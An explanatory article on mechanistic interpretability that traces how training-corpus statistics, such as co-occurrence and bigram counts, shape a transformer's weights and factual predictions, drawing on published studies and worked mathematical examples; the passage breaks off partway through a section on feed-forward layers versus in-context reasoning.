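# How training-data statistics pass through the layers of a language model: what mechanistic interpretability can trace

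## What does it mean to trace a word statistic from the training text to a model's output?

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, or parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts so that the model predicts a large body of text, the training corpus, as well as it can. Nobody enters facts or word counts into the weights directly, but counts taken on the corpus, such as how often two names appear in the same document, predict much of what the trained model gets right and wrong. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a neural network, offers tools for investigating where in the weights a count had an effect and how that effect reaches the predicted word.

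### Frequent facts and frequent mistakes

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) made the best-known measurement of the effect in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. For each trivia question, they counted the training documents that mention both its subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where Dante was born. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were roughly ten such documents and more than 55% when there were ten thousand.

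The team found that human annotators did best on the questions with the fewest matching documents, which suggests that models don't do worse on rare questions simply because those questions are harder. The comparison is loose, though, because the annotators had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them. For stronger evidence, the team trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, once on a full corpus and once after deleting every matching document for a sample of questions, about 30% of the text. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that had once had many matching documents and hardly changed on those that had few. This is good evidence that the documents matter but weaker evidence that the count itself does, because deleting a document removes both the sentence that states the fact and the co-occurrence of the two names.

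Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) later followed the effect through training in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*. They tested 1,197 facts in 12 languages on many checkpoints (copies saved during training) of OLMo-7B, an open seven-billion-parameter model. For each fact, they counted the documents in OLMo's training corpus, Dolma, that contain both its subject and its object. The correlation between the logarithm of that count and the probability of correct recall was weak at 5,000 and 10,000 training steps, reached 0.95 by step 30,000, and was 0.93 at step 400,000. English accuracy reached about 80% by step 50,000 and barely improved afterwards.

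Despite the correlation of 0.93, the count describes average recall over many facts much better than it describes recall of any one fact. Liu and colleagues also looked for the best cut-off in each language, predicting that the model would recall every fact above it and fail on every fact below it. In English the best cut-off was 108 documents, and it sorted 82% of the facts correctly. But the model recalls about 80% of the English facts anyway, so a rule that always predicted success would do nearly as well. The model also recalled many facts in languages where they were rare, mostly when the English version was common.

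A model's mistakes also reflect frequencies in its training text. Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, gave GPT-J, an open six-billion-parameter model, sentences to complete. For "Bell Labs is owned by", the right answer is Nokia, which appears with Bell Labs in 1,744 documents of the training corpus. GPT-J answered Google, which appears with Bell Labs in 5,167. In 38% of the model's failures, the wrong answer co-occurred with the subject more often than the right one did.

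That share rose to 95% where the right answer almost never appeared with the subject, and fell to zero where it appeared far more often than other answers. Some of this gradient is arithmetic, because almost any wrong answer will have a higher count than a right answer that hardly ever appears with the subject, whatever the model is doing. The overall 38% and the individual cases are therefore more informative than the extremes. Co-occurrence is also often a useful guide. When Kang and Choi restricted the candidates to answers that fit the relation, always picking the one that appeared most often with the subject recovered about 60% of the facts, as many as GPT-J did.

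The effect persists in bigger and newer models, although its nature may have changed. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked models for scholarly references on 24 topics and checked them against bibliographic databases. Across 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, model size and the number of scholarly works on the topic together explained 60% of the variance in the quality of the references.

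In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) distinguished storing a fact from being able to recall it. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the original Wikipedia passage that leads up to it. By that test, GPT-5 and Gemini-3 stored 95–98% of 2,150 facts, and the rates for popular and obscure facts differed by only a few percentage points. When the same facts were tested with ordinary questions, the gap often exceeded 25%. If that is right, someone who looks only for where facts are stored could find both common and rare ones and miss that frequency affects how easily the model recalls them when asked.

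### Which count?

A corpus statistic is any count or frequency measured on the training text, and the studies above use several that are easy to confuse. Unigram frequency is how often a single token, such as "Google", occurs, regardless of its neighbours. A bigram is a pair of adjacent tokens, and bigram statistics measure how often one token directly follows another, as "Labs" follows "Bell". A co-occurrence count is how often two terms appear in the same stretch of text, adjacent or not. For example, 5,167 documents mention both Bell Labs and Google, though many of them may contain nothing about ownership.

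The choice of count matters because different counts can favour the same wrong answer. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) found that 20–40% of wrong answers co-occurred with the entity in the question more often than the correct answer did, while about 40–70% were more popular entities than the correct answer. A model might therefore produce a name because it is famous, even if it has no special tie to the subject.

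Even with a co-occurrence count, a researcher must choose which word or phrase in the prompt to count against. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) describes a model that was asked which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Vikram Adve and wrongly answered the Association for Computing Machinery. That name has an overlap score of 0.0785 with the phrase "computer scientist", compared with 0.0099 for the correct answer, but its score with Adve's name is only 0.0006. To explain this error, a researcher would therefore need to trace the wrong answer's association with "computer scientist" rather than with Adve's name.

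### One prompt through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains their computation step by step. We return to the example "Bell Labs is owned by" and assume each word is one token.

The model first looks up each token in a table called the embedding matrix to get a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Each vector starts a residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. Because layers only add to the stream, a later layer can cancel what an earlier one added only by adding its negative.

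Each layer then runs several attention heads side by side. An attention head moves information from earlier token positions to the current one, and its work divides into two parts. The query-key pathway decides which positions the head attends to. At "by", the head computes a query from the current stream $x_i$ and compares it with a key from every position $x_j$ up to and including its own. The softmax function turns the resulting scores into positive weights $a_{ij}$ that add up to one. The output-value pathway decides what the head copies from those positions:

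$$a_{ij}=\mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right),\qquad \text{output}_i=\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}\,W_O W_V x_j$$

Here the $W$ matrices are weights and $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the query and key vectors. If a head at "by" puts nearly all its attention on "Labs", it adds little to the stream at "by" except $W_O W_V$ times the vector at "Labs". By that layer, the vector at "Labs" may also carry information about "Bell", because a head in an earlier layer may have moved it there. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, stress that which positions a head attends to and what information it moves are separable, because they depend on different matrices. A corpus statistic could in principle affect either.

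An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token in the prompt and predicts the token that followed it. Its predictions can look like memorised word pairs. For example, if a prompt contains an invented name such as "Bell Zorp", an induction head raises the score of "Zorp" the next time "Bell" appears, even if the pair never occurred in the training corpus.

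After attention comes the feed-forward layer, also called an MLP, which transforms the vector at one position without looking at the others. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix, giving $W_2\,g(W_1 x_i)$. It then adds the result to the stream. Layer normalisation rescales the vector to a standard size before each attention or feed-forward layer reads it from the stream, and again before the output.

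After the last layer, the model takes the stream at "by" and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which gives a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax then converts the logits to probabilities. When GPT-J answers "Google", the logit for "Google" at this position is higher than the logit for "Nokia".

Every component only adds to the stream, so the logits can be written as a sum. Ferrando and colleagues show that this sum has one contribution from each attention head, one from each feed-forward layer and one from the original embedding, provided we treat the last rescaling as a fixed number. In principle, this lets us identify which parts of the network raised the logit for "Google". But the counts 1,744 and 5,167 appear nowhere in the computation, and any effect they had was on the matrices during training.

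### A model with no layers

Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with all its layers removed, which is simple enough that the whole route from count to output can be written out. The model embeds the current token and immediately unembeds it, so the logits are a column of $W_U W_E$, the unembedding matrix times the embedding matrix. Without attention, the model can't use earlier tokens. Its prediction of the token after "peanut" depends on "peanut" alone, so the best it can do is store a table of bigram statistics.

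Suppose "peanut" occurs 100 times in the corpus, followed by "butter" 80 times, "oil" 15 times and "shell" 5 times. Suppose also that the logit for each next word is the natural logarithm of that word's count.

| Next token | Count | Logit (log of count) | Exponential of logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| butter | 80 | 4.382 | 80 | 0.80 |
| oil | 15 | 2.708 | 15 | 0.15 |
| shell | 5 | 1.609 | 5 | 0.05 |

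Softmax takes the exponential of each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials. The exponential undoes the logarithm, so what comes out is each count divided by the total:

$$p(\text{butter}\mid\text{peanut})=\frac{e^{\ln 80}}{e^{\ln 80}+e^{\ln 15}+e^{\ln 5}}=\frac{80}{100}$$

The logarithms of the proportions 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 work just as well. They are the same three logits with 4.605, the logarithm of 100, subtracted from each, and softmax ignores any constant that shifts all the logits together. (Every token that never follows "peanut" would need a logit of minus infinity. A real model makes do with a very low one.)

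Two consequences carry over to larger models. First, differences between logits encode ratios between counts. The logit for "butter" exceeds the logit for "oil" by 1.674, the logarithm of 80/15. Second, the output does not preserve the absolute counts. A corpus with 80,000, 15,000 and 5,000 occurrences would lead to exactly the same probabilities, so nobody could work out from this output how often "peanut" appeared.

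The model also compresses the table. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a full bigram table has 2.5 billion entries, while an embedding and an unembedding matrix with vectors of length 768 together hold about 77 million numbers. The product of the two matrices can therefore only approximate the table, and because the entries share parameters, no single weight stores the statistic for "peanut butter".

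Every transformer with layers keeps this direct path from embedding to unembedding, because the original embedding stays in the residual stream as one term of the sum. Elhage and colleagues point out that the path no longer holds the full bigram table, because other components predict some of the same pairs. What remains in it often seems to help with pairs that no general grammatical rule covers, such as "Obama" after "Barack". So even a plain bigram count can be spread over several parts of the model. The direct path could not carry a count like the one for Bell Labs and Google, because the token before the answer is "by".

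### Three links

Tracing a statistic means establishing three links. The first is from the corpus to the weights. In the peanut model, training on the counts 80, 15 and 5 shapes the values in $W_U W_E$. The second is from the weights to the activations, the vectors the network computes when it processes a particular prompt. Here, the token "peanut" selects its embedding. The third is from the activations to the output, where multiplying the embedding by $W_U$ and applying softmax gives probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. One can check each link by hand in a model of this kind.

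In a model with dozens of layers, each link becomes a research problem, and the common methods address different links. Probing trains a simple model, the probe, to read a property from a network's internal vectors, so it bears on the second link, whether the activations carry a trace of the statistic. Activation patching tests the third link by replacing an internal vector with one from another run and measuring how the output changes. Circuit analysis tries to connect the second link to the third by looking for a circuit, a set of components and connections that together carry out an identifiable computation.

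None of these methods shows on its own that a count in the corpus produced the weights in question. Success on one link also doesn't guarantee success on the next. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) class probes as correlational unless an intervention backs them up, because a probe can read a property from a vector that the model doesn't use. They also warn that an analysis may find one real causal pathway and miss others that contribute to the same behaviour.

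The most direct test of the first link is to change the corpus and train again. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) describe a way to do this with less compute than full retraining. They pick facts that a model has learned by a given checkpoint, find the documents in the preceding batch of training data where subject and object co-occur, edit those documents, and rerun training on that batch from the previous checkpoint. They can then compare two models whose training differs only in the edited text. Their results support a link between co-occurrence and behaviour, but indicate that co-occurrence is not the only cause.

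### Why so much of the evidence comes from Pythia and OLMo

Such an experiment needs the corpus, the order in which training used it, the checkpoints, and the optimizer state (the running quantities that the training algorithm keeps alongside the weights). Companies rarely release these for their strongest models. Pythia and OLMo are two open model families that supply much of what researchers need. Pythia's corpus is the Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection, and OLMo's developers publish both training data and intermediate checkpoints. Liu and colleagues say they studied a single model mainly because few models come with both checkpoints and a documented corpus.

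An open corpus lets researchers ask narrower questions about the count. *LUMOS* (2026) searched the entire OLMo 2 training mix for exact matches of names and could therefore identify entities that occur exactly once. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) counted how often an entity appears separately from how often a particular name for it appears. Both counts correlated with accuracy in Pythia-12B, the entity count more strongly. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) used 105 checkpoints saved during training to track when facts become available, and repeated the analysis on 102 checkpoints of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model.

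For closed models, researchers estimate training-data frequencies from other sources. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) uses general word-frequency lists to estimate how often a country's name occurs in training, so the same measure applies to open and closed models. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) takes its frequencies from a public corpus and treats its findings as associations, because the tested models may have learned from a different mixture. Kandpal and colleagues compared five corpora and found that their document counts for the same trivia questions had rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. A substitute corpus can therefore rank facts from rare to common fairly well, but it cannot show how often a given sentence appeared in a given model's training, or at what point.

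Sometimes the statistic has not been counted in the training text. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models on questions where a familiar association points to the wrong answer. One example asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, which leaves the car at home. The proposed explanation is that training text links short distances with walking far more often than it links car washes with bringing a car. That may be true, but Hu and colleagues assume these frequencies and do not measure them, so the first step of the trace is missing.

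Open models in which researchers can freely vary a statistic are often too small to learn, from ordinary text, the facts whose frequency is in question. Training a model from scratch on altered data is affordable mostly at small scale, and small models learn few rare facts. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) reports that models of 163 million parameters could not reliably learn such facts from natural text, so the experimenters had to add synthetic text containing them.

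## How do word counts get written into the weights during training?

In the model with no layers, the right values of $W_U W_E$ reproduce the proportions for "peanut". But training doesn't start from those values, and the direct path is only one part of a transformer. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, Im, Oh and colleagues (2026) worked out which corpus statistics enter which matrices of an attention-based model early in training, and in what order.

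### An older result about word vectors

The idea that learned weights can amount to a table of counts is older than the transformer. The program word2vec, popular in the 2010s, learns two vectors for each word, one for the word itself and one for its role as context. It raises the dot product of pairs that occur near each other in the corpus and lowers the dot product of random pairs. *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (Levy and Goldberg, 2014) showed which dot products are best for this objective.

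Suppose word $w$ and context $c$ occur together $\#(w,c)$ times, and the program draws $k$ random pairs for every real one. It will then also meet $(w,c)$ as a random pair about $k\,\#(w)\,\#(c)/|D|$ times, where $|D|$ is the total number of real pairs. The best dot product is the logarithm of the ratio of real to random meetings:

$$\vec w\cdot\vec c=\log\frac{\#(w,c)\,|D|}{\#(w)\,\#(c)}-\log k$$

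The first term is the pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often two words occur together than expected from their separate frequencies. If a pair occurs 60 times when 20 would be expected by chance, and $k$ is 1, the best dot product is log 3, or about 1.10. The two sets of vectors therefore factorise a co-occurrence matrix, meaning that their product approximates it.

The result is exact only if the vectors are long enough for every dot product to take its own value. Shorter vectors force compromises, and the objective penalises errors on frequent pairs more heavily. When Levy and Goldberg trained word2vec on 1.5 billion tokens of Wikipedia with $k=1$, it ended 29% away from the best possible value of the objective with vectors of length 500, and 7% away with vectors of length 1,000. (Co-occurrence statistics also shape the geometry of the vectors inside deep transformers,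 according to *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026).)

Levy and Goldberg describe the solution that training approaches, and Im and colleagues describe the early part of training in a model with attention.

### The first step writes bigrams into the output matrix

Their model is a transformer with attention layers but no feed-forward layers. Each token's embedding is a fixed vector with a one in that token's slot and zeros elsewhere, so the residual stream has one slot per vocabulary word. Every row and column of every matrix therefore corresponds to a known word, which makes the weights readable. The output matrix serves as the unembedding matrix. Each layer also has a query-key matrix and a value matrix, which covers the whole output-value pathway.

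Training uses gradient descent, which at each step changes every weight a little in the direction that most reduces the loss. The loss is the average negative log probability the model gave to the actual next token. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the step size. The analysis is simplest if all weights start at zero, though the theorem also allows very small random values.

With all weights at zero, all logits are zero, and the model gives each of the $|V|$ tokens in the vocabulary the same probability, $1/|V|$. At each position, the gradient step pushes up the logit of the token that came next and pushes all the logits down by an amount proportional to $1/|V|$. Because the stream at that position contains only the current token $i$, the step changes only row $i$ of the output matrix. Averaged over the corpus, the change is $\eta B$, where

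$$B_{ij}=P(i)\,P(j\mid i)-\frac{P(i)}{|V|}$$

Here $P(i)$ is the unigram frequency of token $i$, meaning its share of all tokens, and $P(j\mid i)$ is the share of $i$'s occurrences that $j$ directly follows. Im and colleagues call $B$ the bigram map.

If a vocabulary has four tokens, "red" makes up 0.2 of the text, and "ball" follows "red" 0.7 of the time, then the entry for "red" and "ball" is 0.2 × 0.7 − 0.2/4 = 0.14 − 0.05 = 0.09. If "truck" follows "red" 0.2 of the time, its entry is 0.04 − 0.05 = −0.01. This entry is negative because "truck" follows "red" less often than the 0.25 expected if all four tokens were equally likely.

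The factor $P(i)$ matters for anyone trying to trace a frequency. Suppose "blue" had exactly the same followers as "red" but made up only 0.02 of the text. Its entry for "ball" would be 0.009, a tenth as large. In the finished peanut model, how often "peanut" occurred made no difference to the output, but at this stage the model's predictions after a common word have moved further from uniform than its predictions after a rare one. (The entries are also proportional to frequencies rather than to their logarithms, so this is not yet the solution that the no-layer model would reach.)

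### The later steps write context into attention

The value and query-key matrices remain at zero after the first step. The value matrix can affect the logits only through the output matrix, so its gradient is zero while the output matrix is zero. At the second step, the output matrix is $\eta B$, so the value matrix begins to change.

The query-key matrix is still zero, so each position attends equally to itself and every position before it. The gradient for the value matrix therefore depends on which tokens tend to appear anywhere before a given token. Im and colleagues call this statistic the context map, $\Phi$. In "the pond contains fish", three tokens precede "fish", and each contributes one third to its entry in the row for "fish". $\Phi$ averages these contributions over every position in the corpus, then subtracts a constant from each column so that the column sums to zero.

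Of the three maps, this one is most similar to the co-occurrence counts that predict recall of facts. Unlike those counts, it links "pond" to "fish" only where "pond" comes first, and it covers one training sequence (200 tokens in the main experiment) rather than a whole document. In a corpus of children's stories, the strongest entries for "fish" include "pond", "lake", "water" and "boat".

After the second step, the value matrix is approximately $\eta^2\,\Phi^\top B^\top$. Read from left to right, the product maps an attended token such as "pond" to tokens that tend to come later in the text, such as "fish", and then maps those to the tokens that usually come directly before them. Adding these preceding tokens to the stream helps predict "fish" because the output matrix at this stage only records which tokens follow which, so it produces "fish" when its input contains the words that "fish"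 follows.

Multiplying the value matrix by the output matrix gives the full effect of attending to a token, which is proportional to $\Phi^\top B^\top B$. The product $B^\top B$ is the interchangeability map. Leaving aside the subtracted constants, its entry for tokens $i$ and $j$ is

$$P(i)\,P(j)\sum_{k}P(k\text{ came before}\mid i)\;P(k\text{ came before}\mid j)$$

The entry is large when both tokens are common and the same words tend to precede them. "Ball" and "truck" score highly because both follow "red" and "the". In the children's stories, "they" scores highly with "she", "he" and "it", and "happy" scores highly with "excited", "sad" and "scared". Opposites such as "happy" and "sad" can fill the same position in a sentence, so the map reflects similarity in grammatical role more than in meaning. Attending to "pond" therefore raises the logit of "fish" and, to some degree, the logits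 of other words that could replace "fish".

The query-key matrix first changes at the third step. Suppose the text reads "the pond had big fish" and the model is at "big". If attending more to "pond" would have raised the logit of "fish", the step increases the entry that makes "big" attend to "pond". Because attention weights must add up to one, the adjustment depends on how much "pond" would have helped compared with the other available tokens. Averaging these adjustments over the corpus gives a matrix that Im and colleagues call $Q$. An entry of $Q$ is large when the earlier token tends to raise the logit of whatever follows the current one. The same calculation, grouped by distance instead of by word, gives the first values of the model's position weights, which govern how far back it attends.

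### Why the output matrix learns first

Each matrix can grow only after the matrices between it and the output have grown, because its update is multiplied by them. The output matrix has no matrices after it, so it grows in proportion to $\eta$. The update to the value matrix is $\eta$ times an output matrix of size $\eta$, or $\eta^2$. The update to the query-key matrix is $\eta$ times an output matrix of size $\eta$ times a value matrix of size $\eta^2$, or $\eta^4$. The theorem gives the coefficients after $s$ steps, and the last column of the table lists their values after five steps at a learning rate of 0.005.

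| Matrix | Leading statistic | Coefficient after $s$ steps | Five steps, $\eta=0.005$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | $B$ (bigram map) | $s\,\eta$ | 0.025 |
| Value | $\Phi^\top B^\top$ (context map, then bigram map reversed) | $\binom{s}{2}\eta^2$ | 0.00025 |
| Query-key | $Q$ (built from the context and interchangeability maps) | $\left(3\binom{s}{4}+2\binom{s}{3}\right)\eta^4$ | 0.00000002 |

The leading statistics are the same in every layer. In this account, any differences in what the layers do develop later in training.

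The proof covers only a very short period of training. It requires $s\eta$ to stay below both $5/(8\sqrt{T})$ and $1/(12L)$, where $T$ is the sequence length and $L$ the number of layers. With three layers, sequences of 200 tokens and a learning rate of 0.005, this limits the proof to five steps. The error bounds are also loose, especially for the query-key matrix. After five steps, the theorem allows an error of about 0.00003 in that matrix, more than a thousand times the coefficient in the table. So the evidence that real query-key matrices resemble $Q$ has to come from experiments.

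### How well the formulas match trained models

Im and colleagues trained a three-layer model of this kind on TinyStories, a collection of short, simple children's stories, keeping only the 3,000 most common words. They compared each learned matrix with its formula by cosine similarity, which is 1 when one matrix is a positive multiple of the other.

At a learning rate of 0.005, the lowest similarity at any checkpoint in 100 epochs (passes through the data) was 0.9985 for the output matrix, 0.9992 for the value matrices and 0.9995 for the query-key matrices. With a vocabulary of 10,000 word pieces instead of whole words, the lowest similarity over ten epochs was 0.998. At a learning rate of 0.05, which takes the model roughly ten times as far, similarity stayed above 0.9 for every matrix for 30 epochs and above 0.7 after 100. By then the loss had fallen from 8.00, about what a uniform guess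 over 3,000 words gives, to 5.35. A hundred epochs is about 3,200 steps, so the formulas remain informative long past the point where the proof guarantees their accuracy.

The team also removed from each matrix the part that lies along its formula and measured the loss again. Removing the bigram part of the output matrix raised the loss from 5.35 to 8.29, slightly worse than a uniform guess. Removing the corresponding part of a single value matrix raised it to between 6.19 and 6.53. Doing the same to the query-key matrices never raised the loss above 5.36.

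The theory predicts this order. Because of it, a statistic can at this stage be present in the query-key weights, in almost exactly the form the theory predicts, while having practically no effect on the word the model predicts. Someone who inspected only the weights would have established the link from corpus to weights and could easily have assumed that the statistic also affected the output.

Pythia-1.4B is a harder test because it has feed-forward layers, several heads per layer, layer normalisation and learned embeddings, so nobody can read word-to-word associations directly from its weights. Im and colleagues fed it one token at a time and recorded the vectors entering and leaving each layer. For attention, they averaged the query-key products of all heads in a layer and used the recorded vectors to translate the result into a word-by-word table. They then compared the model's covariance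 matrices, which show which tokens it treats alike, with those computed from the formulas. For the formulas, they used 100,000 samples of OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, rather than the Pile, Pythia's training corpus. FineWeb, another web collection, gave very similar results.

Early in training, the match was strong in every layer for the token vectors and in every layer but the first for attention. It then faded, starting with the earliest layers. The heads also diverged from one another. The team examined individual heads in layers 2, 13 and 24, and those in layer 13 specialised first.

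The Pythia result is weaker evidence than the TinyStories one, because two models can treat the same tokens alike without having similar weights, and many corpus statistics would group "happy" with "sad". The Pythia result still suggests that something like the predicted structure appears in a model of ordinary design and that later training partly replaces it.

### What the theorem leaves out

The theoretical model has no feed-forward layers or layer normalisation. When the team repeated the Pythia comparison without the feed-forward output, the results hardly changed except in the first layer. The team hypothesises that feed-forward layers at first play much the same role as the value matrix. It remains unclear how their roles differ later, a question others have studied through the noise in the gradients. The lack of normalisation matters because, in this account, a word's frequency is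 partly reflected in the size of its contribution, which rescaling would change.

The theorem also assumes plain gradient descent, while developers usually train large language models with Adam or a similar optimizer. Adam divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients, so a weight with a tiny gradient can still take a step of normal size. The factors of $\eta$, $\eta^2$ and $\eta^4$ may therefore not hold under Adam, even if the dependence of one matrix on another does.

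Evidence from Pythia complicates the claim that the output matrix learns first. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured what information the final vectors contain separately from how well the output matrix uses it. They gave Pythia-6.9B sentence openings such as "The keys to the cabinet", where the verb should be "are", not "is". By step 512, a probe on the final vectors could tell singular from plural subjects almost perfectly, but the model still chose between the verbs at chance.

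In a second test, on Pythia-1B, they passed the vectors from an early checkpoint through the output matrix of a later one. The matrix from step 1,000 lowered the loss on vectors from step 256 by 1.50 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms), so at step 256 the output matrix lagged behind the rest of the network in training. The matrix changed most between about steps 512 and 1,600, or 0.4–1.1% of the way through training.

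The two findings are compatible, because a matrix can get the largest early updates without being the first to converge. In the theoretical model, the embeddings never change, so row $i$ of the output matrix always means "after token $i$". In Pythia, the embeddings and layers change throughout training, so the output matrix has to keep adjusting to them.

The timing also depends partly on training settings. He and colleagues trained small 31-million-parameter models that differed only in the learning rate of the output matrix. A higher rate made that matrix develop earlier and closed the gap between probe and output sooner, while the models' final losses stayed within 0.06 nats of each other. *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (2026) gives some support for the original order in a quite different setting. It analyses a single attention layer that learns to recognise whether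 a string contains a given symbol, and finds that attention can lag behind the output layer there too.

### From bigrams to longer contexts

*Context Staircase* (Yao, Hang and Xu, 2026) extends the analysis to the embeddings, which Im and colleagues hold fixed. Through the direct path, each training step pulls a token's embedding towards the unembedding vectors of the tokens that follow it, in proportion to how often each one follows. For example, the embedding of "red" moves towards the unembedding vectors of "ball" and "truck". The size of the pull is again proportional to the token's own frequency.

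Feed-forward layers first reinforce the same statistic. At the start of training, their input is little more than the embedding of the current token, so they can learn only which tokens tend to follow it. Once attention adds a comparable amount to the residual stream, their input mixes several tokens, and the weights can start to encode statistics of larger combinations. This argument assumes that the initial weights are small, so that each additional context token in a statistic multiplies its learning signal by another small factor and delays learning until the weights have grown.

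Yao and colleagues checked the prediction while training a 0.7-billion-parameter model on 36 billion tokens. They measured whether tokens with similar embeddings also tended to be followed by similar tokens. The correlation rose quickly from almost zero to a peak near the start of training, then declined to a stable level above zero. The embeddings still reflected the bigram statistic, but it no longer dominated them. The test covers only the 200 most frequent tokens, so it provides little evidence about the rare names that models often get wrong.

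Learning simple statistics first can slow a model down when those statistics contain nothing useful. In one of the team's small experiments, a network learned to add two numbers between 1 and 20 and give the remainder after dividing the sum by $M$. If $M$ divides 20, every number is followed equally often by every answer, so the simplest statistic can't distinguish one number from another. Training took thousands of epochs in exactly those cases.

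Studies of model behaviour found a similar progression before there was a theory of the weights. In *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, Chang and Bergen (2021) found that models' predictions first approached unigram frequencies during training, then bigram probabilities, and then moved away from both. The theorem explains the bigram stage but not a separate unigram stage before it, since even the first training step writes bigram entries. One possible reason for the difference is that ordinary embeddings overlap, unlike those in the theoretical model, and a model can use the overlap to raise the probability of common words after every token at once.

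Simple statistics continue to affect a model's predictions throughout training. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) compares models' predictions with the frequencies of n-grams, runs of $n$ adjacent tokens. The predictions of larger models move further towards 5-gram frequencies than those of smaller models, but they still give common words more probability than the 5-gram frequencies imply.

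Late in training, a model can also infer bigram statistics from the prompt, as an induction head does with a single word pair. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) reports tests of Pythia-12B on artificial text that follows only the bigram statistics of the Pile. After training step 8,000, the model began to infer those statistics from the prompt.

Counts predict much less about abilities that combine several steps. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) examines when a multilingual model first translates a word correctly. The frequencies of the source word and its translation, together with how often the two appeared within 150 characters of each other, explained only 8.7% of the variance in timing. This figure is hard to interpret because each pair's occurrences were counted only up to the step at which the model learned it. Pairs learned late had more time to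 accumulate occurrences, which could hide a tendency for frequent words to be learned first.

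## Do feed-forward layers hold word associations while attention reads the context?

Im and colleagues' theory of early training leaves out feed-forward layers, which hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters. In small models, the evidence supports the popular account that these layers store simple associations learned from the corpus, such as "the" after "in", while attention finds information in the prompt. The account doesn't hold for every kind of statistic, but where it does, anyone tracing a corpus statistic knows which part of the weights to search.

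### Keys and values

The account owes much to Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. For a feed-forward layer with input $x$ and non-linear function $f$, they treat the rows of the layer's first matrix as keys $k_i$ and the rows of its second matrix as values $v_i$:

$$\mathrm{FF}(x)=\sum_i f(x\cdot k_i)\,v_i$$

Each key detects a pattern. The better the input matches $k_i$, the larger the multiple of $v_i$ that the layer adds to the residual stream.

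The team studied a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. They picked 160 of its 65,536 keys at random and found the 25 pieces of training text that activated each key most. Graduate students then looked for patterns in these texts and found at least one for every key. A key in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in layer 13 responded to text ending in a time range, such as "between 3 pm and 7". Keys in layers 1–9 mostly detected surface patterns such as a shared last word, while keys in layers 10–16 more often detected shared topics.

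The evidence about values is weaker. The team multiplied each value by the unembedding matrix to see which token it promoted most, then checked whether that token came next in the text that most activated the matching key. In layers 1–10 it almost never did. In higher layers the agreement rose to only 3.5%, though that is thousands of times the chance rate. A typical input also activated hundreds of keys per layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token was not the top token of any single value. So even if these layers store corpus statistics, a single key-value pair will rarely hold one.

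### A bigram table in a feed-forward matrix

Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, worked out what a stored statistic could look like. They trained two-layer transformers on artificial text in which most characters follow the bigram statistics of Shakespeare. A few "trigger" characters instead have a fixed successor within each sequence that changes from one sequence to the next, so the model has to find the successor in the prompt.

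In the simplified version of the model, the feed-forward layer is a single matrix and the embeddings are random vectors that never change. Random vectors with many dimensions are nearly orthogonal (their dot products are close to zero), so one matrix can store many pairs of them with little interference. The following matrix would store the bigram statistics:

$$W_F=\sum_{i,j}\log P(j\mid i)\;w_U(j)\,w_E(i)^\top$$

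Here $w_E(i)$ is the embedding of token $i$ and $w_U(j)$ is the unembedding vector of token $j$. If we multiply this matrix by the embedding of "peanut", the terms for other tokens nearly vanish, leaving the unembedding vectors of "butter", "oil" and "shell", weighted by the logarithms of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. The unembedding matrix turns these weights into logits, so the result is the same table as in the model with no layers, stored in a different place.

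During training, the feed-forward matrix quickly learned to predict the bigram statistics, while the induction head that handles the triggers took longer to form. The matrix later deviated from the formula. Bietti and colleagues suggest that it had begun to use the induction head's output as well. If so, the two components' roles were most distinct early in training.

### One trigger, two possible continuations

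Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, designed a task in which both kinds of prediction compete after the same token. The task has one trigger character, and each sequence has its own answer, drawn at random from 65 characters. The token after a trigger is the answer with probability $1-\alpha$, or a generic token with probability $\alpha$. The generic token is the same in every sequence, much as "the" can follow "in" whatever the text is about. Every sequence ends with the trigger, and the model must predict the next token.

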